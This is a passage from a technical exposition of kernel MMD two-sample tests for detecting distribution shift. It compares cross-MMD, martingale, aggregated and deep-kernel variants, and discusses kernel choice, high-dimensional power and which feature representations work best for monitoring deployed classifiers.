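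The method splits each sample into two halves. The analyst estimates the witness function, without its scale factor, from the second halves, X₂ and Y₂, then evaluates this estimate, f̂, at every point in the first halves, X₁ and Y₁, and compares the two averages. Dividing by the standard error gives

z = (average of f̂ over X₁ − average of f̂ over Y₁) / √(s_X²/n₁ + s_Y²/m₁),

where s_X² and s_Y² are the variances of the values of f̂ on X₁ and Y₁, and n₁ and m₁ are the numbers of points in those halves. Dividing by an estimated standard error is called studentising. A 5% test rejects if z is above 1.645.

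Once the second halves are fixed, f̂ is an ordinary function and its values on the first halves are independent. The statistic then resembles the one in a two-sample t-test, and the central limit theorem applies to it. The harder part of Shekhar and colleagues' proof shows that the normal limit still holds when the second halves are random and f̂ changes with the sample size. For a fixed kernel, they need only a finite fourth moment, which a Gaussian kernel always has. They also prove the limit, under further conditions, for kernels and dimensions that change with the sample size.

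The price is power, because each estimate of the difference uses only half of the data. Shekhar and colleagues describe the loss as a factor of about √2 and give a rule for converting the power of one test into the other:

power of permutation test ≈ Φ(z_α + √2 (Φ⁻¹(power of cross-MMD) − z_α)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and z_α is its α-quantile, −1.645 for α = 0.05. The rule comes from formulas for simpler Gaussian problems, but in their simulations it predicted the permutation test's power accurately. They call the loss slight. By this rule, however, a shift that the permutation test detects 80% of the time is one that cross-MMD detects only about 55% of the time. The loss is small only when both tests have power close to α or close to 1. For weak shifts, about 40% more data would make up for it.

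The permutation test and cross-MMD both take time proportional to the square of the sample size, but cross-MMD does the calculation only once instead of repeating it for every shuffle. Shekhar and colleagues report that this makes it hundreds of times faster. The gain may be smaller in practice, since a permutation test can store the kernel matrix and only add up its entries in a different arrangement after each shuffle. When the data are embeddings of 2,000 numbers each, computing one kernel value takes about 2,000 multiplications, so the 200 extra additions per value needed for 200 shuffles add relatively little time. Cross-MMD is most attractive when the kernel is quick to compute or the matrix is too large to store.

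### The martingale MMD

Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, obtain a normal null distribution without splitting the samples. They arrange the data in pairs, as the wild bootstrap does, and go through them in order. At each pair they estimate the witness function from the earlier pairs only, and measure how well it separates the new x_i from the new y_i. With h_ij as above, the result for pair i is

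D_i = (1/i) Σ_{j<i} h_ij, for i = 2, …, n,

and the test statistic is

η = Σ_i D_i / √(Σ_i D_i²).

If P = Q, the new x_i and y_i are interchangeable, so the expected value of D_i is zero whatever the earlier pairs were. The running total of the D_i is therefore a martingale, meaning that its next change always has an expected value of zero. By a central limit theorem for martingales, η is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a 5% test again rejects when η exceeds 1.645.

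The eight-point example shows how the calculation works, though three terms are far too few for the normal approximation. With the pairs (0, 4), (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 7) in that order, D_2 = 0.601, D_3 = 0.446 and D_4 = 0.188. Their sum is 1.235 and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.772, so η = 1.60, just below the threshold. The result depends on the order of the pairs, and starting with (0, 4) and (3, 7) gives η = 0.95. The statistic cannot exceed √(n − 1), which is 1.73 here, so even perfect separation would only just pass the threshold.

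Like cross-MMD, the statistic takes quadratic time and needs no permutations. How much power it loses depends on the strength of the shift. For a fixed difference between P and Q, Chatterjee and Ramdas show that the variance of the estimate in large samples is 5/4 times the usual variance, so the standard error is about 12% larger.

The loss is greater for weak shifts. The formulas for the two estimates imply that the martingale estimate has a lower signal-to-noise ratio than the full paired MMD estimate, by a factor of about 1.4 with 100 pairs, 1.5 with 200 and 1.9 with 4,000. For cross-MMD the factor stays near 1.4 at every sample size. This fits the results Chatterjee and Ramdas report for digit images. With 100 images in each sample, the martingale test had about the same power as cross-MMD and clearly more than the linear-time and block tests. They show that, up to logarithmic factors,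 the martingale test can detect the weakest shifts that any test could detect at a given sample size, but they leave open whether it can do so without those factors.

Their theory also does not cover the common practice of setting the bandwidth to the median distance between the observed points, because it allows the kernel to depend on the sample size but not on the data. They used this bandwidth in their experiments anyway, and the null distribution still looked standard normal.

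### Measured type-I error

Schrab and colleagues checked calibration by repeatedly drawing both samples from the same distribution and counting rejections at α = 0.05. The table gives their results over 5,000 repetitions for a single kernel with the median distance as its bandwidth. If the true type-I error were 5%, 95% of such experiments would give rejection rates between roughly 4.4% and 5.6%.

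| Data | Gaussian kernel, permutations | Gaussian kernel, wild bootstrap | Laplace kernel, permutations | Laplace kernel, wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one dimension | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Uniform, two dimensions | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.2% |

All twelve rates are close to 5%, even though the digit images have 784 dimensions and their distribution has no known formula. In the same experiment, a version of the test that combines many kernels rejected between 5.9% and 6.3% of the time on the digits, which chance would not easily explain with 5,000 independent repetitions. Schrab and colleagues regard these rates as close enough to 5%. Their proof also covers the combined test, so the excess more likely comes from how the experiment drew its images than from the method.

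The tests that rely on a normal limit are also well calibrated in large samples. Chatterjee and Ramdas compared five tests on normal data in ten dimensions, and all kept to the 5% level when the samples were large. With only ten points per sample, the permutation and martingale tests still kept to that level, but cross-MMD and the block test did not. Cross-MMD had only five points from each sample to estimate a witness function and five more to evaluate it. The permutation test is safer for batches of this size because its guarantee does not depend on a limit, and it takes almost no time to compute.

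## How the kernel is chosen and what that does to power

The permutation test keeps the type-I error at or below α for any kernel fixed in advance, but its power depends heavily on the kernel. On the same samples from a benchmark described below, the test detected the change in 5.5% of trials with one Gaussian kernel and in 96% with another that differed only in bandwidth.

### The power formula

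Suppose that P and Q differ and that each sample has n points. The estimate is still an average of the four-term expressions h_ij, but it is no longer degenerate. For a fixed pair (x_i, y_i), the average of h_ij over all possible second pairs is f(x_i) − f(y_i), where f = μ_P − μ_Q is the witness function before scaling. This value varies from pair to pair, so an ordinary central limit theorem applies. In large samples,

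√n (MMD²_u − MMD²) is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance σ² = 4 (Var f(X) + Var f(Y)).

In this section σ is this standard deviation, and w is the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel.

The test rejects when n · MMD²_u exceeds a threshold r, which comes from the permutations. Subtracting the true value n · MMD² from both sides and dividing by √n σ leaves a standard normal variable on the left, so

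power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n σ)).

The first term is how many standard errors the true MMD² lies above zero, and it grows with √n. The second is how many standard errors the threshold lies above zero, and it shrinks as n grows because r approaches a constant. In large samples the first term determines the power, so the best kernel is the one with the largest signal-to-noise ratio, MMD²/σ. Liu, Xu and colleagues base their method on this argument in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*.

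Maximising MMD² alone would not work as a way to choose a kernel, because multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD², σ and r by 100 and leaves every test decision unchanged. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) makes the same point and therefore compares kernels by the power of a permutation test instead of by their MMD values.

When the samples differ in size, the formula in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) uses the smaller size as n and gives the larger sample's variance less weight. A hospital that compares 200 new patients with 10,000 earlier ones therefore gains little from adding more earlier patients. If the two variances are similar, the ratio with unlimited earlier patients is only about √2 times the ratio with 200.

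### What the bandwidth does

If w is much larger than the distances in the data, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2w²). Putting this into the definition gives

MMD² ≈ ‖E[X] − E[Y]‖²/w²,

which is the linear-kernel MMD² on a different scale, so almost only a difference in means registers. If w is much smaller than the distances, every point resembles only itself. The unbiased estimate leaves self-similarities out and then depends on the few pairs of points that happen to lie very close together.

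In this example, a laboratory value is normally distributed with mean 0 at two clinics, but its standard deviation is 1 at one and 1.5 at the other. The table shows how the test performs at α = 0.05 with three bandwidths and 100 patients from each clinic.

| Bandwidth w | MMD²/σ | Threshold term, r/(√n σ) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 6.4 | about 11% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.8 | about 80% |
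| 10 | 0.18 | 15 | about 6% |

(The powers allow for the noise that remains even when P = Q. The formula leaves it out and would give almost zero in the top and bottom rows.)

The signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes across the three bandwidths, and the widest has the highest ratio. Their power differs because they need different thresholds. With w = 10, chance differences between the two sample means produce much larger estimates than the difference in spread does, so the threshold has to be high. With 3,000 patients from each clinic, all three bandwidths would detect the change almost every time. Maximising MMD²/σ is therefore suited to large samples and can lead to a poor choice of bandwidth for a batch of a hundred.

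### The median heuristic

The most common default sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of points in the pooled data. In the clinic example this is about 1.2, close to the best bandwidth in the table. The heuristic fails when P and Q differ on a much smaller or larger scale than the typical distance between points, as Schrab and colleagues note.

The standard demonstration uses a synthetic dataset called Blob. P consists of nine round normal clouds on a three-by-three grid, one unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.17. Q has the same centres and spreads, but in every cloud except the middle one the two coordinates are correlated, which stretches the cloud along a diagonal. The median distance between points is about 1.4, eight times a cloud's standard deviation, so a kernel with that bandwidth blurs each cloud into its neighbours. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative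 Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) measured the power of several tests on Blob over 1,000 repetitions. With 360 points per sample, the Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth rejected 5.5% of the time, no better than chance. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth chosen on extra data rejected 96.2% of the time.

So the bandwidth should match the scale of the change. To measure how closely, Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, replaced a small share of a window of text embeddings with a compact cluster of known radius. He then recorded which of 24 bandwidths best separated altered windows from unaltered ones. Over 26 estimates of the best bandwidth, from three combinations of embedding model and text collection, the median ratio of best bandwidth to cluster radius was 1.12. The middle half of the ratios ran from 1.01 to 1.52.

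The full range, from 0.65 to 4.07, is much wider. In the setting with the largest spread, performance peaked at two bandwidths, one near the cluster's radius and one near the median distance of the whole window, and the peaks were so close in height that chance decided which was higher. Kaleche left out a 27th run because it had no clear best bandwidth. All the changes were also compact clusters. The result is a reasonable guide for someone who knows what scale of change to expect, but a hospital monitoring for unknown problems usually does not know this.

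One way to avoid this problem is to use several bandwidths at once. Chatterjee and Ramdas combined Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of one, two and four times the median distance in their martingale test, and power rose considerably. A mixture of Gaussian and Laplace kernels, all with the median bandwidth, did not bring the same improvement.

### Deep kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats every region and every direction alike. No single bandwidth suits Blob perfectly, because the clouds stretch in different directions. Liu and colleagues replace the fixed kernel with one that a neural network helps to define:

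k(x, y) = [(1 − c) κ(g(x), g(y)) + c] q(x, y).

Here g is a neural network that turns a data point into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original data, and c is a number between 0 and 1. Two points count as very similar only if they are close in both the original data and the features. The constant c keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network gives different inputs the same features.

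The method has two stages.

1. Split each sample into a training part and a test part. On batches from the training part, compute the unbiased estimate of MMD² and an estimate of σ, and adjust the network, c and both bandwidths by gradient steps that increase the ratio of the two.
2. Fix the kernel and run an ordinary permutation test on the test part.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated ratio converges to the true one under conditions on the network and the data. Training therefore finds the best kernel in the family if that kernel is unique and the optimiser succeeds. Their bound on power suggests that the share of data used for training should shrink as the dataset grows.

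They compared the deep kernel with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they tuned for the same ratio, and with a classifier test. The classifier test trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and checks whether its accuracy on new points beats chance. The table gives some results at α = 0.05.

| Comparison | Deep kernel | Tuned Gaussian | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons, 5,000 points each | 69.9% | 65.9% | 59.2% |
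| Real and computer-generated handwritten digits, 400 each | 99.6% | 36.3% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs, about 1,000 each for testing | 74.4% | 31.6% | 45.2% |

The deep kernel's advantage is large for images and small for the collision data, which have only four variables. Part of the gain comes from the training objective. Across four datasets, the same kernel averaged 76.1% power when trained to maximise the ratio, 64.6% when trained to maximise MMD² alone, and 59.7% when trained as a classifier.

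Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, dispute that a kernel is needed. They train a function h to predict 1 for points from P and 0 for points from Q, and then compare its averages on held-out data. For samples of equal size, they show that after the best rescaling of h the squared prediction error is

1 / (4 (1 + SNR²)),

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the difference in averages. Minimising the squared error therefore maximises power, and any standard regression software can do it. This removes much of the engineering, although the method still needs a training split.

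A kernel trained in this way picks up whatever difference is easiest to detect, whether or not it is harmful. If a hospital replaces its scanners in the same month that a new disease appears, the kernel may learn to detect the change of scanners instead of the disease. Image classifiers are substantially less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built to resemble CIFAR-10, than on the original, so a rejection there would have been a useful warning. But the deep kernel would have learned to separate the two sets just as readily if accuracy had stayed the same.

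### Choosing a kernel on the tested data

Choosing the kernel on the full samples and then testing on them avoids the loss of power from splitting the data, but it can raise the false alarm rate. For example, take the eight points 0, 1, …, 7 and suppose that P = Q, so all 70 divisions into two labelled samples of four are equally likely. The points can form two groups of four in 35 ways. For each way, define a kernel that equals 1 for two points in the same group and −1 for two points in different groups.

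If the analyst fixes one of these kernels in advance, the estimate is largest only when the two samples match the kernel's two groups. This happens in 2 of the 70 divisions, and the 5% test rejects only then, so its type-I error is 2.9%. If the analyst instead looks at the samples first and picks the kernel whose groups match them, the p-value is 2/70 whatever the data are, so the test always rejects and its type-I error is 100%.

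The permutation argument fails because the analyst fitted the kernel to the observed division and not to the shuffled ones, so the B + 1 values are no longer all produced in the same way. A neural network that can memorise its training points has as much freedom to fit the observed division as a choice among the 35 kernels. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that a test which reuses its data like this will reject a true null "far too often". *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) calls such a test "naive" and includes it as an example of using the wrong null distribution.

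One remedy is to choose the kernel again for every permutation. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, cite a general theorem that a permutation test of the strict null is valid for any statistic if the analyst recomputes all of it after each shuffle. With 999 permutations, a deep kernel would need 1,000 training runs. The test can also lose power. In the eight-point example, every shuffled division would get a kernel that matches it perfectly, so all 70 values would be equal and the p-value would always be 1.

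The test also stays valid if the kernel is chosen from the pooled points without the sample labels, and the same kernel can be used for every permutation. Biggs and colleagues note that this gives the median heuristic its first formal justification. An analyst can also train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, on all the data and run the test on its features. But without the labels, the analyst cannot tailor the kernel to the difference between P and Q.

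Splitting the data avoids the problem because the test part isn't used to choose the kernel, but it lowers power. In English and colleagues' Blob results, with 360 points per sample, power was 55.7% when half the points were used to choose a Gaussian bandwidth and half to test. It was 96.2% when they chose the bandwidth on 360 extra points and tested on all 360 original ones. Too small a training part reduces power further because the kernel then fits noise.

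### MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE

Two methods use all the data for testing and still adapt to the scale of the change. Both start from a collection of kernels, typically Gaussian and Laplace kernels with many bandwidths.

MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, runs a test with each kernel and rejects if any of them rejects. Ten independent tests at 5% would together have a type-I error of about 40%, so each test needs a stricter level. Dividing α by the number of kernels would control the error but lose power, since tests with similar bandwidths tend to reject together. MMDAgg instead uses a second set of permutations to estimate how often at least one test would reject under the null, and sets the individual levels so that this estimate is at most α. Schrab and colleagues prove that the type-I error of the whole procedure is at most α at any sample size. In their experiments, power stayed close to that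 of the best single kernel even with 12,000 kernels.

MMD-FUSE combines the kernels into one statistic. For K equally weighted kernels it is

(1/t) log [ (1/K) Σ_k exp(t · MMD²_k / √N_k) ],

where MMD²_k is the unbiased estimate with kernel k, N_k is proportional to the sum of squared kernel values over all pairs in the pooled data, and t is a positive constant. Dividing by √N_k puts the kernels on a common scale, so multiplying one of them by 100 changes nothing. The logarithm of the average exponential is a soft maximum, which lies between the largest term and that term minus log(K)/t. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives the reason for not taking the plain maximum: it increases as kernels join the collection, whether or not they are relevant.

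MMD-FUSE keeps its level by the theorem above, because the collection of kernels and the N_k depend only on the pooled data, and the test recomputes the rest of the statistic after each shuffle. It needs only one set of permutations, so it takes less compute than MMDAgg.

English and colleagues compared both methods with single-kernel tests on Blob and on images of handwritten digits, with 200 images per sample and five changes of increasing difficulty. The "extra data" row gives results for the Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they chose using additional points.

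| Test | Blob, 180 points | Blob, 360 points | Digits, easiest change | Digits, third change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, median bandwidth | 5.2% | 5.5% | 25.4% | 8.4% |
| Gaussian, split data | 19.5% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Gaussian, extra data | 51.4% | 96.2% | 80.6% | 15.8% |
| MMDAgg | 40.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 58.5% |
| MMD-FUSE | 40.3% | 93.1% | 100% | 62.2% |
| English and colleagues' test | 52.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 76.9% |

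Combining kernels gives clearly higher power than the median heuristic or data splitting. On the digits, it also has higher power than the Gaussian kernel chosen on extra data, but that data was only 200 further images per distribution, so the chosen bandwidth was probably far from the best one. In the clinic example, bandwidths with very different power had nearly the same signal-to-noise ratio, and when that happens sampling noise can easily lead to the wrong choice.

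The test in the last row is not an MMD test; it gradually morphs one sample into the other and checks whether the process looks the same in reverse, as it should when P = Q. It beat the other tests on two benchmarks in its inventors' own comparison, which did not include a deep kernel. Liu and colleagues report 98.5% power for their deep kernel on Blob, with 360 points per sample for testing and a separate sample for training. MMDAgg reached 93.5% without any training data. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares its test with deep kernels. That test rescales MMD by a term that depends on how concentrated the two distributions are, and combines kernels as MMD-FUSE does. On five benchmarks, its power was higher than or comparable to that of MMD-FUSE, MMDAgg and the deep kernel.

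These results suggest that a hospital with a few hundred new patients a week would do better with MMDAgg or MMD-FUSE than with a deep kernel, unless it has spare data from both distributions to train the kernel. It seldom has spare data from the new distribution when a shift has only just begun.

### High-dimensional data

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) showed that the MMD test can lose power as the number of dimensions d grows, because the MMD itself may shrink towards zero while the estimation error stays the same. Some researchers had concluded that the test works equally well in any dimension because the error of the MMD estimate has a bound that does not depend on d.

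Reddi and colleagues also explained why earlier simulations had disagreed. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and Q is the same distribution with a different mean. If the mean moves by 1 in every coordinate, each added dimension gives the test more evidence, but if it moves by 1 in only one coordinate, the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays at ½ for every d. This divergence measures how much each observation helps to tell two distributions apart. Reddi and colleagues call alternatives fair when it stays constant as d grows. Power against fair alternatives fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic worked best for normal data with a Gaussian kernel, but much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace-distributed data with a Laplace kernel.

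With the median bandwidth, the single-coordinate shift gives an MMD² of about 0.3/d when d is large, and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.86/(n√d) under the null. MMD² is therefore about 0.35 n/√d standard deviations, so n has to grow in proportion to √d to keep the power constant. A shift that takes 100 points to detect in 100 dimensions would take roughly 1,000 in 10,000 dimensions.

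The test can therefore be more sensitive to a harmless shift than to one that affects the model. A new scanner that slightly brightens every pixel changes all the coordinates at once, so the shift is easy to detect even if the classifier ignores brightness. If a model relies on one laboratory value among hundreds, a change in that value alone is hard to detect.

In high dimensions, a test with a Gaussian kernel also detects fewer kinds of change. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two standard normal points averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 90. Over that range the kernel is almost a linear function of squared distance, so a test with the median bandwidth behaves like one with a very wide bandwidth and detects mainly differences in means. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar failure in a related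 test of whether two random vectors are independent. In high dimensions, that test has almost no power when the vectors depend on each other only nonlinearly and their components are uncorrelated.

Later theory describes the loss of power more precisely but does not remove it. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2015), in *On the High Dimensional Power of a Linear-Time Two Sample Test*, derived the power of the linear-time MMD test against a shift in means. At a constant signal-to-noise ratio, its power tends to 1 if the sample size grows faster than the dimension. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) cites a proof that the studentised MMD estimate approaches a normal distribution under the null when both sample sizes and the dimension grow together. This result makes the threshold easier to set but does not increase power.

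For density differences of smoothness s, the smallest difference that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(4s+d)), and MMDAgg comes very close to this limit. With s = 2, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about six times as much data in two dimensions and about 23,000 times as much in 50. These figures describe the worst case over all smooth differences. Real shifts are often easier to detect, but no choice of kernel can improve on the worst case.

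A test can gain power only by giving up some generality. Biggs and colleagues point out that a kernel that ignores redundant or unimportant features is not characteristic, but can give a test more power in practice than a characteristic kernel does. Analysts who monitor images or text commonly do this by running the test on a pretrained network's features instead of the raw data.

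## The feature space the test is run on

An MMD test on features first passes every data point through a function φ, such as a neural network, and then compares the two sets of outputs. Its null hypothesis is no longer P = Q but the feature-level null:

φ(X) and φ(Y) have the same distribution, where X comes from P and Y from Q.

If P = Q, this is always true. It can also be true when P and Q differ, because φ may give different inputs the same output. The choice of φ therefore determines which changes the test can detect.

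The permutation test needs no adjustment to run on features, because k(φ(x), φ(y)) is itself a kernel on the original data. If the features have the same distribution under P and Q, they are exchangeable and the test rejects with probability at most α, even if P and Q differ in some way that φ discards. This bound holds at any sample size, and it limits both the false-alarm rate when the discarded change is harmless and the power when it is harmful.

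This guarantee fails if φ is learned from the reference sample. A network that has partly memorised its training data makes more confident predictions on that data than on new data from the same distribution, so a test that uses the training data as its reference can reject even if P = Q. Rabanser and colleagues avoided the problem by learning each representation on training images and comparing validation images with test images. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a detector that trains a small network on the original labelled data and takes the reference features from the same data. Holding out part of the original data for the reference would be safer.

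### A harmless shift and a harmful one

Suppose a model receives two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂. The label is the sign of x₁, and the model has learned this rule exactly. After deployment, the mean of x₂ moves from 0 to 0.1. The model's accuracy stays at 100%, so the shift is harmless.

With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 on both inputs, the squared MMD is about 0.0011. This is small but above zero, so a test on the full inputs will almost always reject once the samples are large enough. The model's output depends only on x₁, whose distribution has not changed, so the MMD on the output is zero. A test on the output at the 5% level therefore rejects at most 5% of the time at any sample size.

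The label could instead be the sign of x₁ when x₂ is below 2 and the opposite sign when x₂ is above 2. Only 2.3% of the original points have x₂ above 2, so a model that predicts the sign of x₁ is right 97.7% of the time. If the mean of x₂ then moves to 2, half the points have x₂ above 2, and accuracy drops to 50%. A model trained mostly on adults could fail like this on a children's ward. After the shift, the squared MMD on both inputs is 0.32, which a test would detect almost every time with 20 points per sample. The squared MMD on the model's output is still exactly zero.

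The output does not depend on x₂ in either case, and the unlabelled data cannot show whether x₂ matters. An analyst who tests only the output is assuming that x₂ can safely be ignored.

Real models rarely ignore an input completely. If the first model had learned to predict the sign of the score x₁ + 0.05x₂ instead, the harmless shift would raise its error from 1.59% to 1.60% and move the average score by 0.005. The feature-level null would be false, and a test on the score would reject it given enough points, but it would need hundreds of times as many as a test on both inputs.

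Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, prove a general version of this. For any continuous φ that is not constant, a generic change in the input distribution also changes the distribution of φ(x). "Generic" means that an arbitrarily small adjustment to the new distribution removes any exception. Rabanser and colleagues likewise speculate that a reduced representation will seldom hide a shift completely unless an adversary designs the shift that way. But the proof gives no lower limit on the size of the change in φ(x), so a harmful shift may still be too small to detect there. The proof also applies to harmless shifts, which will usually change the distribution of φ(x) too.

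### What each representation keeps

| Representation | What it keeps | What it discards or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Everything, including noise and inputs the model ignores | Nothing, but power tends to fall in high dimensions |
| Principal components | The directions in which the training data vary most | Directions with little variance, even if the label depends on them |
| Random projections | Random mixtures of the inputs, which roughly preserve distances | Changes confined to a few inputs, which the mixing dilutes |
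| Autoencoder features | What the network needs to reconstruct the input | Small details that hardly affect the reconstruction |
| Softmax outputs | The probability the model gives each class | Differences between inputs that receive the same probabilities |
| Pretrained embeddings | Patterns that helped with the network's original task | Patterns that were no use for that task |

Reducing data to its leading principal components can keep features the model ignores and discard ones it uses. If x₂ in the example had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the first principal component would be x₂, which the first model ignores. An analyst who kept only that component would discard x₁.

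Even a test on raw inputs involves a choice of features, because a Gaussian kernel depends on the units of each input. An input recorded in grams contributes a million times as much to the squared distance as the same input in kilograms. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, therefore rescaled every column by its mean and standard deviation in the reference data before testing a large table from the online retailer Trendyol.

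Pullu and colleagues left identifier columns in the table because monitoring systems often receive them. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares one column at a time by the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejected at every position in the data, whether or not they had introduced a change there. They trace this to two identifier columns whose values differed between the reference rows and the later rows. Their ordinary MMD test also rejected at 98% of the positions without an introduced change. They suspect that inconsistent bandwidths caused these rejections, but the same identifier columns could also explain them.

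Softmax outputs have a theoretical justification for label shift. Let C_ij be the probability that the model predicts class i when the true class is j. Under label shift these probabilities stay the same, so after the shift

share of predictions in class i = Σ_j C_ij × (share of true class j).

If the matrix C is invertible, different class proportions always produce different proportions of predictions. A test on the outputs can therefore detect any label shift, though it may need more data to do so. This is the basis of black-box shift detection, which Rabanser and colleagues extend to other kinds of shift.

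But the outputs can change without the model performing worse. In the earlier example of two round classes whose proportions reverse, the share of points the model assigns to class 1 falls from 69% to 31%. A test on the outputs would easily detect this change, although the accuracy stays the same.

The tested features can also include the label, if it is available. Pullu and colleagues ran tests on 20 artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and labels changed but the distribution of the inputs did not. MMD detected the change in every stream when the label was included. They note that a change in how often each label occurs could account for some of this success. A hospital that waits weeks for outcomes could not use such a test as an early warning.

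### *Failing Loudly*

*Failing Loudly* is the founding study of how the representation affects shift detection. Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). They altered 10%, 50% or all of the test images, for example by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, or making adversarial changes (tiny pixel changes computed to make a classifier fail). They also removed some or all of the images of one class. They repeated each experiment on five random splits and tested at α = 0.05.

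The principal components, random projections and autoencoders each reduced an image to 32 numbers, and the softmax outputs gave ten. Each representation was tested with a permutation MMD test, whose bandwidth was set by the median distance, and alternatively with a separate KS test on each number, with α divided by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). The table shows how often each test detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

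| Representation | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 28% | 55% | 36% | 54% |
| Principal components | 38% | 55% | 36% | 54% |
| Random projections | 31% | 54% | 27% | 55% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | 33% | 56% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 59% | 38% | 55% |
| Softmax outputs | 35% | 50% | 47% | 70% |

MMD detected shifts most often on the features of an untrained autoencoder, whose weights are random. Its detection rate was 43% on these features and 28% on raw pixels, which is a substantial gap, but the small differences between neighbouring rows could be partly chance. All the MMD rates at 100 images are below 50% because many of the shifts were weak or affected only a tenth of the images.

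Softmax outputs gave the best results with KS tests but the worst with MMD at 1,000 images. The bandwidth probably explains part of this. A confident classifier gives one class a probability near 1 and the others near 0. With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten pairs of images belong to different classes, and their outputs lie about 1.4 apart. The median rule sets the bandwidth on that scale, so a fall in confidence from 99.9% to 99% hardly changes the kernel. A KS test depends only on the order of the values and can detect such a fall easily. Softmax outputs may therefore still contain the information MMD missed, and a smaller bandwidth, or a test on the scores before the softmax step, might recover it.

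Detection rates also varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. With 1,000 images, the MMD test on untrained-autoencoder features detected strong noise every time but weak noise in only 7% of cases. It detected adversarial changes in 40% of cases, compared with 83% for KS tests on softmax outputs. Adversarial changes are designed to alter the model's output, so it makes sense to look for them there.

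### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu and colleagues repeated three of the tests: KS on raw pixels, KS on random projections, and MMD on raw pixels. For each test, the average absolute difference from the original detection rates across sample sizes was between 3.0 and 5.3 percentage points. For MMD with 1,000 images, the difference was only 0.7 points. The largest discrepancies were for KS on random projections, whose detection rate was about 14 points lower than in the original at both 10 and 1,000 images. They have no full explanation for the gap at 1,000 images.

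The reproduction supports the original figures for raw pixels but did not test the autoencoder features or softmax outputs, so the evidence for the ranking of representations still comes mainly from the original study.

Its breakdown by shift type shows what a test on raw pixels misses. The table gives detection rates with 1,000 images.

| Shift | Dataset | MMD on raw pixels | KS tests |
|---|---|---|---|
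| Altered images and missing classes | MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| Altered images and missing classes | CIFAR-10 | about 60% | about 60% |
| Images of one class removed | MNIST | 60% | at most 27% |
| Images of one class removed | CIFAR-10 | 27% | at most 13% |
| Adversarial changes | CIFAR-10 | 7% | 0% |

Adversarial changes are made to damage the model, yet they were almost undetectable in the pixels, where the 7% detection rate was barely above the 5% expected with no shift. In the original study, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 83% of adversarial shifts across MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even if they caught every shift on MNIST, they must have caught about two thirds on CIFAR-10.

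Pullu and colleagues also tried a faster MMD test that replaces the Gaussian kernel with 500 random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the pixels. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of images instead of quadratically. In 60 comparisons without a shift, its false alarm rate was consistent with 5% at every sample size. It detected 15% of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10, so it did not solve the problem either.

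### Two harmless shifts in standard datasets

Rabanser and colleagues also tested MNIST's official split into training and test images, which researchers usually treat as two samples from one distribution, and detected a shift. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A separate KS comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

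The difference is real but does little harm. Rabanser and colleagues' own check for harmful shifts classed it as harmless, and a simple network that Arnal and colleagues trained on MNIST correctly classified 98.6% of the official test images, so the shift cannot have lowered that network's accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The other case uses COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The reference images showed the objects at angles from 0° to 175°, and the new images showed them from 180° to 355°. The tests found a clear difference between the two groups, but none when all the angles were shuffled together. The classifier performed as well on the new angles as on the old ones.

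For someone monitoring the classifier, both rejections would have been false alarms.

### Outputs and inner layers

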